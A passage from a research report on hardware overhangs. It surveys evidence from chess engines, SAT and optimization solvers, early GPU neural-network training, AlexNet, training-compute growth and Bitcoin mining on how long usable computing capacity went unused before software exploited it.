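The cores may have gone unused because parallel programs were too hard to write, or because most users had no need for such programs. The distinction matters for AI because AI developers want enormous amounts of computing power. If the cores stood idle mainly for lack of demand, we can learn little from desktops about how long AI developers would leave usable capacity idle.

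The desktop studies contain a good deal of evidence that demand was missing. Office programs left the Mac Pro idle more than half the time, and Blake and colleagues thought one thread was fast enough for these programs. Photoshop's TLP fell between 2000 and 2010, which they attributed to faster cores.

The tests on the Atom machine help to separate the explanations, because there users did have to wait. One Atom core was only about 30% as fast as one core of the Mac Pro. The tester reported long waits in almost all the tests and found office programs particularly sluggish. Word left the machine idle only 35% of the time instead of 74%, but its TLP was still just 1.3. When the tester visited a series of complex websites, the machine was almost never idle, yet the browsers kept only about two of its four threads busy. More speed would have helped, and threads were available, but the programs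 could not use them. Blake and colleagues concluded that software was the main limit.

Demand may still have mattered. Software companies wrote for the computers that most customers owned. Word was already fast enough on those, so the frustration of a few people with slow machines was little reason to rewrite it. Some of the work may also have been impossible to divide among cores, in which case Amdahl's law would have limited the benefit. Technical difficulty and low demand are compatible explanations, since a difficult rewrite is worthwhile only if enough people will pay for the result.

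Larus's history of earlier hardware gains is some evidence that people had not run out of uses for speed. Single processors became 52 times faster over about a decade on a standard set of tests, and software used most of the improvement. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, joked that software is a gas because it expands to fill any computer. The processor speed and memory that Microsoft recommended for Windows rose about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip.

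One of Larus's examples is the Windows print spooler, the program that prepares documents for the printer. Its design had changed little between 1995 and 2008, so one might have expected it to run about 50 times faster by then. Oliver Foehr, a developer at Microsoft, worked out why it didn't. New functions, mainly for security and notifications, had slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and more elaborate printer drivers had slowed it by another factor of 2. Sharper printing in full colour had increased the data for a page from 1 megabyte to 96. Memory had also improved more slowly than processors.

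Software companies used other gains to make programs easier to write. Larus found that showing "Hello World" in a pop-up window took about 21 times as much computation as printing it as plain text in the language C++, and about 31 times as much in C#, a newer language that automates more of the programmer's work. Users benefited too. Larus's longer 2008 report of the same title mentions the spelling and grammar checks that Word runs in the background, which Larus had come to regard as essential.

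These examples do not show how much of the total went to each use. Larus called the explanations hypotheses, because nobody had systematically measured how software's use of resources changes over time. But the examples do suggest why extra cores were a poor replacement for faster ones. A faster processor speeds up every line of a program, so developers could use the gain for thousands of small additions. A second core helps only if a task is large enough to be worth dividing. Larus thought this ruled out using extra cores for most of the small improvements through which software normally develops. Users still wanted better software, but much of what they wanted needed a faster single core.

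Larus's account also suggests that programmers could make software more efficient without using more cores. Developers usually stopped tuning a program once it ran acceptably on a typical computer, when it might still be using twice the resources it needed. Other researchers had found that one business application made 268 calls to small subprograms and created 70 data objects to convert a single date from one format to another. Larus expected programmers to take more interest in removing such waste once single processors stopped getting much faster.

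Developers did use the new hardware fairly quickly when users were waiting for a demanding task that was easy to split across cores. In 2000, the parallel video player in Flautner's tests was a research project. By 2010, similar code was in mainstream video players, and home users' video encoders could keep eight cores busy. This supports part of an objection that readers of Bostrom raised to overhangs, that people do not leave valuable hardware unused for long. Much of the unused desktop capacity was worth little to its owners, or would have cost more to exploit than they would have paid. AI training resembles video encoding more than word processing, because it is demanding, splits well and has users who want it to go faster. The long delay in office software is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would overlook a large and accessible gain for a decade.

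## Experiments that run new software on old hardware, and the reverse

Thread counts and release dates show that software lagged behind hardware, but they don't show how much more an old computer could have done with better programs. AI Impacts proposed measuring this by running programs from one period on computers from another. Researchers and hobbyists have run such tests on chess, logic problems, planning problems and handwriting recognition.

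### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Chess is convenient for this because programmers have worked on it since the 1950s and can measure their progress precisely. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of

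1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2850. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In 2019 Hippke tested how much hardware a modern program would have needed to play as well as Kasparov, and posted the results on AI safety forums in 2020. The program was Stockfish 8, released in 2016 and one of the strongest conventional chess engines.

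A chess engine chooses a move by examining positions that could follow from it, and a slower computer has time to examine fewer. Hippke therefore imitated old computers on a new one by limiting how many positions Stockfish examined. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against slowed versions of itself and against older engines, which gave a rating for each speed. Hippke then used published benchmarks to convert positions examined into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a rough measure of processor speed, and matched each speed to the year such processors were on sale.

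Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at about 68 MIPS. Intel's 486-DX4, a 1994 desktop processor, ran at about 70 MIPS. With 2016 software, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke compared Stockfish with the best home-computer engines of each period and put the largest gap at just over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

The experiment simulated a 486 rather than running Stockfish on a real one, and the simulation somewhat favored the old machine. Hippke let Stockfish use 1 GB of memory at every speed, which was almost unheard of in a 486 computer, but judged that this inflated the gap by less than a year. The conversion through MIPS is also imperfect. In the benchmarks Hippke cited, a modern AMD chip examined about 47 positions per second for each MIPS, while a 150 MHz Pentium from the 1990s examined only about 20.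 Correcting for this would shrink the gap by about a factor of two. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap of 100-fold or more.

The gap was smaller on the slowest machines. A computer from the era of the 386, the 486's predecessor, can examine so few positions that no program plays very well on it. Engines based on neural networks were also less suited to old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, would have played at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much compute to reach that level. Larger networks might not have run on such a computer at all. Newer methods are therefore not always better on old machines, since some work well only on modern hardware.

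One reader of Hippke's results described the progress since Deep Blue as fairly small tricks specific to chess, such as better opening libraries and faster ways to represent the board. This suggests that the gap between software and hardware closed over many years rather than through a single discovery. Stockfish's developers find out which tricks work by playing new versions against old ones. Programmers in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 on their computers, but they could not have played nearly as many test games.

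### Old chess programs on modern computers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for the reverse experiment, and Hippke reported on it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The first attempt matched a recent Stockfish against Rebel 6.0, from a line of engines that were among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so how much worse it was could not be estimated.

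Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, one from 2013 and one from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running the engine. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three. When Hippke gave the old version eight times as much compute, it gained 189 Elo. That was half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list covering many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap when Stockfish versions played one another. These games all lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke expected but did not show that slower games would give similar results.

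Elo shares like these depend heavily on the starting point, because each doubling of compute helps less than the one before. In tests of another engine, Houdini 3, doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 Elo, while doubling from about 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Stockfish 8 lost only 14 Elo when Hippke halved its time on a modern computer.

The relative importance of hardware and software therefore depends on the level of play. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the compute used by Fritz, the engine that won it. With modern hardware, a team could have won for less than a thousandth of what the compute cost in 1995, so hardware progress was several times more important than software progress for reaching the level of 1995. Software was much more important for reaching the level of 2015, because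 the engines of 1995 gained so little from extra compute at high levels of play that no realistic amount would have been enough.

The factor of 50 is probably the most relevant of these figures for overhangs. It estimates the advantage a team would gain if it suddenly received 20 years of software progress while everyone's hardware stayed the same. The advantage over Deep Blue, which relied much more on raw computing power, would have been far larger.

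### A contest between old and new logic solvers

Chess engines might be unusual, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a similar test on the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver receives a logical formula with many variables, each of which can be true or false, and must either find values that make the whole formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

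Fichte and colleagues, unlike Hippke, ran modern programs on a real old computer. It had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new computer had Intel Xeon processors bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
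| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The margin is small, and it disappears if we count the problems that at least one of a group's three solvers solved, which was 124 for both groups.

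Combining new hardware with new software helped much more than either did alone. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138. About half of the total improvement appeared only when modern solvers ran on a modern computer. MapleSat19 is the clearest example, as it was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues could not fully explain this but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Grasp, by contrast, barely benefited from 20 years of faster computers.

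Much of the software progress came from one idea, learning from contradictions. Solvers of the early 1990s tried values for the variables and backed up when they reached a contradiction. From the late 1990s, solvers also identified the cause of the contradiction and added a rule to the formula to avoid repeating it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote programs for both methods in the same plain style, without hardware-specific tricks. His version of the older method solved at most 6 problems on either computer. His version of the newer method solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Simplifying the formula first raised the older method's total to 45 on the new computer but did not help on the old one.

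This is better evidence for sudden gains than the chess results, because a programmer who knew the idea could have used it at once on existing machines. But the contest does not measure the gain in compute. A solver that finishes twice as many problems may be thousands of times faster on the hardest ones. The choice of problems may also favour the modern solvers, because the problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this collection to tune their programs. On the hardware side, Fichte and colleagues tested only solvers that run on one core, so the new computer's additional cores did not help.

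### Planning problems

Studies of mathematical optimization provide direct ratios. In linear programming, a solver chooses quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to get the best result within limits such as the available labour and materials. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

*Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the beginning and end of that period. On average, hardware had become about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made solvers a further 9 times faster or so on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

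A factor of 50 spread evenly over two decades is a doubling about every three and a half years, far slower than the 43,000-fold gain from algorithms between 1988 and 2003 in LessWrong's example of a production-planning problem. But that was a single problem, and people tend to repeat the most impressive examples. Koch and colleagues also thought their averages considerably understated progress in algorithms. Modern solvers finish many problems within seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, and nobody can calculate a speedup when the old program never finishes. The size of an overhang can therefore vary enormously even within one field, depending on whether people care about doing an old task faster or making a new one possible.

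### A neural network from 1989

The experiment closest to modern AI is a rerun of an early neural network. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had fewer than 10,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, repeated the 1989 work on reading digits in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). The original images were no longer available, so he made a similar set from a later collection. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. His version misread 4.1% of new digits, compared with 5% for the original.

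Karpathy then kept the network the same size and applied methods developed or popularized since 1989. These included a different measure of error to minimize in training, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, slight shifts of the training images to add variety, and "dropout", which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing examples. Together they cut the error rate to 1.6%, a reduction of about 60%. The improved network needed about as much computation to read a digit as the original, so the 1989 workstation could have run it about as fast.

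Training would have taken longer with the new methods, because they needed several times as many passes through the images. On the 1989 workstation, it would have taken perhaps a week or two instead of three days. That was feasible, so better software could have improved results on the same machine. But the gain was modest compared with what researchers achieved later with more data, larger networks and more computing power. Karpathy found it increasingly hard to improve the small network with better methods alone. Using about seven times as many images reduced the error rate further, to about 1.25%, but training on that many with the new methods would probably have taken the workstation more than a month. Larger networks would have taken longer still.

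Researchers in 1989 also probably could not have found all these improvements quickly. A day of experiments on Karpathy's laptop would have taken about eight years on the workstation. Karpathy also knew which methods to try because other people had tested them over three decades on much faster computers. Experiments that remove recent improvements from today's language models one at a time also leave open whether researchers could have found those improvements quickly on older hardware.

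### One calculation, 53,000 times faster

These experiments mix better algorithms with better use of the hardware. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), a demonstration from an MIT course, separates the two by keeping the computer and the number of operations the same. It multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, on an 18-core computer that could in theory perform 836 billion operations per second.

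| Change | Time (seconds) | Speedup from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program in Python | 21,042 | – |
| Same program in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| Same program in C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Different order of steps | 178 | 6.5 |
| Automatic optimization by the compiler | 55 | 3.3 |
| All 18 cores instead of one | 3.0 | 18 |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Blocks divided repeatedly into smaller blocks | 1.3 | 1.4 |
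| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions written by hand, and other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8 |

Python is slow here because another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out each instruction while the program runs, whereas a compiler translates a C program into the processor's own instructions beforehand. The order of the steps matters because a processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together. The computer stored the tables row by row, so a program that moves along the rows uses everything it fetches, while one that moves down the columns wastes most of it. The worst order took 17 times as long as the best. Dividing the work into blocks saves trips to memory, as in the National Research Council's example. Vector instructions let a core perform the same operation on several numbers at once.

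The final program was 53,292 times faster than the first. Using idle cores contributed a factor of 18, and more efficient execution contributed the remaining factor of about 3,000. None of the speedup came from an algorithm with fewer operations. So the idle cores that drew so much attention after 2005 were a small part of what the Python program wasted, even though this task splits among cores unusually well.

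The factor of 53,000 overstates the overhang, because people who needed speed were not multiplying large tables this way. Intel's ready-made library took 0.41 seconds on the same machine, almost exactly as long as Leiserson's final version. Even Python users can call such a library with one line of code. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer describes a quick test in which this made Python more than 3,000 times faster on tables of 1,000 by 1,000. A few experts had written fast code that everyone else could use, much as the Berkeley researchers had hoped experts would do for parallel programs.

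Users of the library had little inefficiency left to remove. Leiserson's fastest program ran at 42% of the computer's theoretical peak speed, so even perfect code could have been only 2.4 times faster. Leiserson also warned students not to expect gains this large for most programs. Matrix multiplication is a short, regular calculation that a few people can tune for years. The same programmer who timed Python had once rewritten a company's recommendation program in C, which cut its running time from about a second to less than a hundredth of a second. Inefficiencies that large probably last longer in programs that only one company uses.

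### Gains that depend on the problem and its size

People choose to study chess and SAT partly because programs for them have improved a great deal, so the cases above are not a random sample. To get a more representative sample, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and more than a thousand research papers. Each family is the set of methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network.

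About half of the families had improved little or not at all since researchers found the first good method, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. The share that had improved at least as fast as hardware was 30% for inputs with a million items and 43% for inputs with a billion.

The share rises with size because better algorithms often make the work grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. Searching an alphabetical list by repeated halving can be about 50,000 times faster than reading from the top when the list has a million names, but only about 100 times faster when it has 1,000. A claim that algorithms for some task have improved a thousandfold therefore means little without the size of the task.

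Sherry and Thompson mostly counted theoretical worst-case steps and left out fixed costs that can make an elegant method slower in practice. Their results support a prediction in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) that software and algorithms would keep making computers faster as transistors stopped shrinking, but that the gains would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

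Matrix multiplication is the most extreme example of the difference between theory and practice. The usual method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that, with each table divided into quarters, seven smaller multiplications could replace the usual eight, although this required more additions. Repeating this for each smaller multiplication reduces the total to about n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the true limit to be 2.

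In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that matrix multiplication with an exponent of 9/4 is possible. In November it published a second proof, that no lower exponent is possible, along with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains both results. If the number of operations were exactly n^2.25, multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices would take a thousand times fewer multiplications than the usual method. But the exponent alone doesn't show that AI chips could save this much work.

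The discovery releases none of that capacity in practice. The exponent describes how the work grows as tables become extremely large, but it omits a constant multiplier that can be enormous. Maier writes that the result would not change practical computing. OpenAI's October proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then gave an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be brought as close to 9/4 as desired, but called it "galactic" because its constants are so large. Even Strassen's much simpler method has had limited use. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) reports that the fully recursive version is faster only for tables too large for any realistic machine, although using part of it can help.

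The November paper may be more useful for thinking about overhangs, because it also gives a minimum of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n tables of every size, whatever the method. The formal version covers the exponent but not this exact minimum. For tables of 10,000 by 10,000, the formula gives 500 million, compared with a trillion for the usual method. If the formula is right, no future algorithm can reduce the number of multiplications at this size by more than a factor of 2,000, and there is no reason to expect a practical one to come close. Researchers rarely have such a limit for other problems. However, it applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary tables, and AI developers can also save compute by accepting approximate answers or designing models that need fewer multiplications.

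## Case histories of hardware that waited for software

Histories of particular chips help show how long people took to discover what the hardware could do and what prompted them, whereas running modern programs on old machines shows only what the hardware could have done. The most relevant history for AI is that of the graphics chip, which companies designed for video games and researchers later used to train neural networks.

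### Neural networks drawn as pictures

A GPU calculates the colour of every pixel on a screen many times a second. Neural networks need similar calculations. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a layer of neurons handling many inputs amounts to one large matrix multiplication.

In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a gaming card from 2002, to run, but not train, a small network that found text in pictures. Graphics cards had no command for multiplying matrices, so Oh and Jung stored the two matrices as images and had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen, in which each pixel's colour was one entry of the answer. The card took 0.53 seconds, about 20 times faster than an ordinary processor, which took 11.7 seconds. Turning the data into images took up nearly 90% of the card's time.

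Training gained much less from graphics cards. In 2005 Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a network to read handwritten digits using about twenty small graphics programs. On Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra, their largest network trained 3.3 times faster than with a basic program on a Pentium 4. However, Intel's math library made the Pentium 2.2 times faster, so the graphics card was only 1.5 times as fast as a Pentium running good code. An ATI card was faster, but it calculated with too few digits, and the network trained on it made about twice as many errors. Neither manufacturer had published how its chip's cache worked, so the researchers had to guess how best to arrange the data.

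In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard reported similar results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. A graphics card made the networks 3.1 to 4.1 times faster, but rearranging the calculation and using a standard library made them 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor. So in 2005 and 2006, graphics cards had little unused capacity that researchers could have used for training.

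### CUDA and the first large gains

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in a language much like C. Ian Buck, one of the three researchers behind the 2005 experiment, had moved to Nvidia and led CUDA's development. Jung's group soon rewrote its text detector in CUDA. *Fast and Efficient Implementation of Neural Networks using CUDA and OpenMP* reports that the new version ran about 15 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. This was no better than the 2004 result, but the programmers no longer needed to know anything about graphics.

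Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled images. They used Nvidia's GTX 280, which had 240 cores, as many as the GPU in Blake and colleagues' Mac Pro. Moving data was the main difficulty. When the card multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, it spent only 0.5% of the time on arithmetic and the rest moving numbers in and out of its memory. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the network's weights on the card during training and sent it images in large batches. A network with 45 million weights then trained on a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with 35 hours on a dual-core processor running well-tuned code. The speedup was 73-fold for this network but only 13-fold for a much smaller one.

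The figure of 73 probably overstates the difference in hardware. The 45-million-weight network was about 11 times the size of another that the researchers tested. The graphics card took 9 times as long to run the larger network, but the ordinary processor took 42 times as long, presumably because its code handled large matrices inefficiently. If the processor's time had grown in proportion to the network, the card would have been about 19 times faster. Even 19 may be too high. In 2010 engineers at Intel, which had an obvious interest in the result, tuned 14 calculations for both the GTX 280 and a quad-core processor, and found that the card was 2.5 times faster on average.

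In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used the same model of card to train plain networks of several layers with back-propagation, a method from the 1970s and 1980s that works backward from the network's errors to adjust each weight. To avoid running out of examples, they distorted the 60,000 training images in a new way on every pass. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for almost five days. It misread 35 of 10,000 digits, while the best earlier methods, all more complicated, had misread 39 or 40. The card sped up training 40-fold, so an ordinary processor would have needed about six months.

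Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published such a simple result before. Deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones. They were better than they looked, but nobody could easily check whether they just needed longer training, because that would have taken weeks or months.

### AlexNet

These results persuaded few people outside the small group already working on neural networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported record results on three sets of small images, this time with convolutional networks. The same group won four image-recognition contests that year. But the data sets were too small for the wins to change the field of computer vision, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum.

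ImageNet was far larger. Fei-Fei Li began the project in 2006, against conventional wisdom, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label photographs. Li's team finished in 2009 and started an annual contest in 2010. In the contest's first two years, the best systems improved only slightly.

The network now known as AlexNet entered the ImageNet contest in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from more than a million examples. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom. In the contest, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading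 computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and that almost all did afterward.

| Work | Graphics hardware | Speedup over an ordinary processor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Radeon 9700 Pro | 20 | Ran a finished network that finds text in pictures |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Up to 3.3 (1.5 over tuned code) | Trained a digit reader |
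| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Card programmed through graphics commands | 3.1–4.1 (about 1.3 over tuned code) | Trained convolutional networks to read characters |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GTX 280 | 13–73 | Cut the training of a network with 100 million weights from weeks to about a day |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | 40 | Set a record on handwritten digits |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | Two GTX 580s | – | Won the ImageNet contest by 11 percentage points |

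### How long the capacity lay unused, and why

The GTX 280 graphics card went on sale in June 2008. Judging by peak speeds, two of them could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in perhaps ten to fourteen days. Each had only a third as much memory as Krizhevsky's cards, so the network would have had to be smaller or spread over more cards. The hardware was therefore nearly good enough about four years before AlexNet, and specialists began using it within about a year of its release.

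Poor programming tools explain much of the delay before 2007 but less of the delay afterward, because by 2009 Raina and colleagues had shown how to train large networks with CUDA and had promised to publish their code.

Missing data explains some of the remaining delay. A network with 60 million weights can memorize a small collection of images, and ImageNet was not ready until 2009. But teams in the 2010 and 2011 contests had data much like Krizhevsky's, and could have bought suitable graphics cards for a few hundred dollars each. The winners in those years did not use deep networks. Disbelief in the method probably explains much of this last delay, since neural networks had been out of fashion for about a decade. Sutskever was unusual in expecting them to keep improving with more data, and had to convince Krizhevsky to try.

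Skill and new ideas mattered too. Krizhevsky was exceptionally good at making code run fast on GPUs, and he still spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. AlexNet also used dropout, which Hinton's group had published only that summer. Dropout was one of the methods that Karpathy later added to the 1989 digit reader.

A rich company could train a network on AlexNet's scale without graphics cards. In mid-2012 Google described a network that had learned, without labels, to recognize cats and human faces, using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6 × 10^17 operations, slightly more than AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17. Graphics cards lowered the price enough that two students could afford an experiment that had previously needed a data centre.

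### The growth of training compute after 2012

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system DeepMind described in 2017, had used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

Later estimates of growth are much lower. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) covers 123 notable systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis, and estimates a doubling time of about six months from 2010 to 2022. It found that growth sped up at the start of the deep learning era, without a sudden jump. The AlphaGo systems also distort the trend because most of their compute went into playing practice games, so Epoch AI left two of them out of one analysis. Epoch's current list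 puts AlphaGo Zero's compute at only about 1,400 times AlexNet's, close to what five years of growth at Epoch's estimated average rate of 4.4-fold a year would produce.

Most of the growth came from using more chips for longer. OpenAI's worked examples make it possible to separate the causes for one large project, Google's 2016 search for better network designs:

| | AlexNet (2012) | Google's design search (2016) | Increase |
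|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400-fold |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5-fold |
| Peak speed of each GPU (trillion operations per second) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7-fold |
| Total compute | | | About 5,400-fold |

Faster chips thus contributed less than a factor of three. OpenAI likewise attributed the growth mainly to researchers' success in using more chips at once and their willingness to pay for them. Krizhevsky's two cards had cost about $1,000, and by 2018 the largest training runs used hardware that OpenAI thought was worth several million dollars. Growth after that still came mainly from spending. Epoch AI found that from 2018 the number of chips in leading training runs grew 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and hardware speed 1.4-fold. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since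 2016.

Some of the hardware for a faster expansion already existed in 2012. That November, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Titan, which had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, became the world's fastest supercomputer. If all the GPUs had worked together at a third of their peak speed, they could have trained AlexNet in about 20 seconds. They could have done as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's training in about ten weeks, even using OpenAI's high estimate for that training.

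Nobody could have used Titan that way at the time. Few researchers had the software to train on many GPUs, and OpenAI notes that as late as 2016, splitting training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. Scientific simulations were also taking up Titan's capacity. AlexNet suddenly improved results on one important task with hardware that anyone could buy, but the much larger expansion that followed took years of engineering and a great deal of new money. Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, in which surplus hardware is ready to use as soon as the software works, fits AlexNet better than it fits the later expansion.

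### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) gives nearly the opposite reading in *The Hardware Lottery*. A "hardware lottery" occurs when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas that do not suit existing machines can look like failures for years.

The early GPU experiments support this. In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues considered several machine learning methods for graphics chips and found neural networks suitable, but rejected most of the others, including decision trees and support vector machines, because they needed too much access to memory. Support vector machines were among the main alternatives to neural networks at the time, and the chips that improved fastest over the next decade happened to be poorly suited to them.

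On this view, most of the delay came from hardware. Researchers popularized back-propagation in 1986, but cheap hardware suited to it took about twenty years to arrive. That hardware was then available for about four years before AlexNet.

If Hooker is right, the most popular algorithms will usually fit existing chips fairly well, which leaves less room for a sudden gain from the same kind of program. But a neglected algorithm might use those chips better, and researchers may overlook it because it seems to perform poorly with their current tools. Text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage together, is a possible example. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware built for today's standard language models could hold it back. Hardware can change too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can create a market for new chips by writing algorithms for them in advance.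 Graphics chips became more precise and easier to program between 2004 and 2012, so the hardware that was supposedly waiting for software was also improving.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners moved to graphics cards much faster. Miners compete to find a number that, when run through a standard scrambling function with recent transactions, gives a result below a set threshold. The first to find one receives new bitcoins. The only practical method is to guess, and each guess is independent, so the work divides perfectly among cores.

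Miners used ordinary processors when Bitcoin began in January 2009. That December, its inventor, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, asked users for a "gentleman's agreement to postpone the GPU arms race", but a few people were mining on GPUs by mid-2010. The Mt. Gox exchange made coins easier to sell from July, and programmers released free GPU mining software in September and October. A good desktop processor could make 10 to 20 million guesses a second, while a high-end gaming card from 2009 could make around 400 million.

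The Bitcoin software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep the average time between successes at about ten minutes, so the difficulty tracks miners' total computing power. The difficulty rose about 1,400-fold between October 2010 and August 2011. Switching from processors to graphics cards accounts for perhaps a 20- to 40-fold increase. The rest came mainly from new miners and additional cards, as the price of a bitcoin climbed from a few cents to about $30 in June 2011.

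Miners could act this quickly because they needed no training data or customers, and each extra guess immediately raised their expected income. AI developers have a similar incentive when a better kernel cuts the cost of a service they already sell, but a weaker one when nobody knows whether a method will work.

### The Intel 386

Intel introduced the 386 processor in October 1985. It could work with 32-bit numbers and address 4 gigabytes of memory, while earlier PC processors worked with 16-bit numbers and reached memory in blocks of 64 kilobytes. But MS-DOS, the standard PC operating system, used the 386 as little more than a faster version of Intel's 1978 processor, and gave programs at most 640 kilobytes of ordinary memory. Most mass-market software moved to 32 bits only after Microsoft released Windows 95 in August 1995.

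Compatibility was the main obstacle, because software companies wanted to sell to people with older computers, which could not run 32-bit programs. Buyers still had a reason to choose a 386, because it ran their existing 16-bit programs faster. Specialists used the 32-bit mode sooner. Versions of Unix ran in it in the late 1980s, and some MS-DOS programs, including the 1993 game *Doom*, used add-on software to reach it.

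This gap can't be expressed as a single ratio. Programs that handled large numbers or a lot of data had much to gain, but most PCs of the late 1980s had no more than a few megabytes of memory, so most of the 4-gigabyte address range would have been useless with any software.

### The Cell processor

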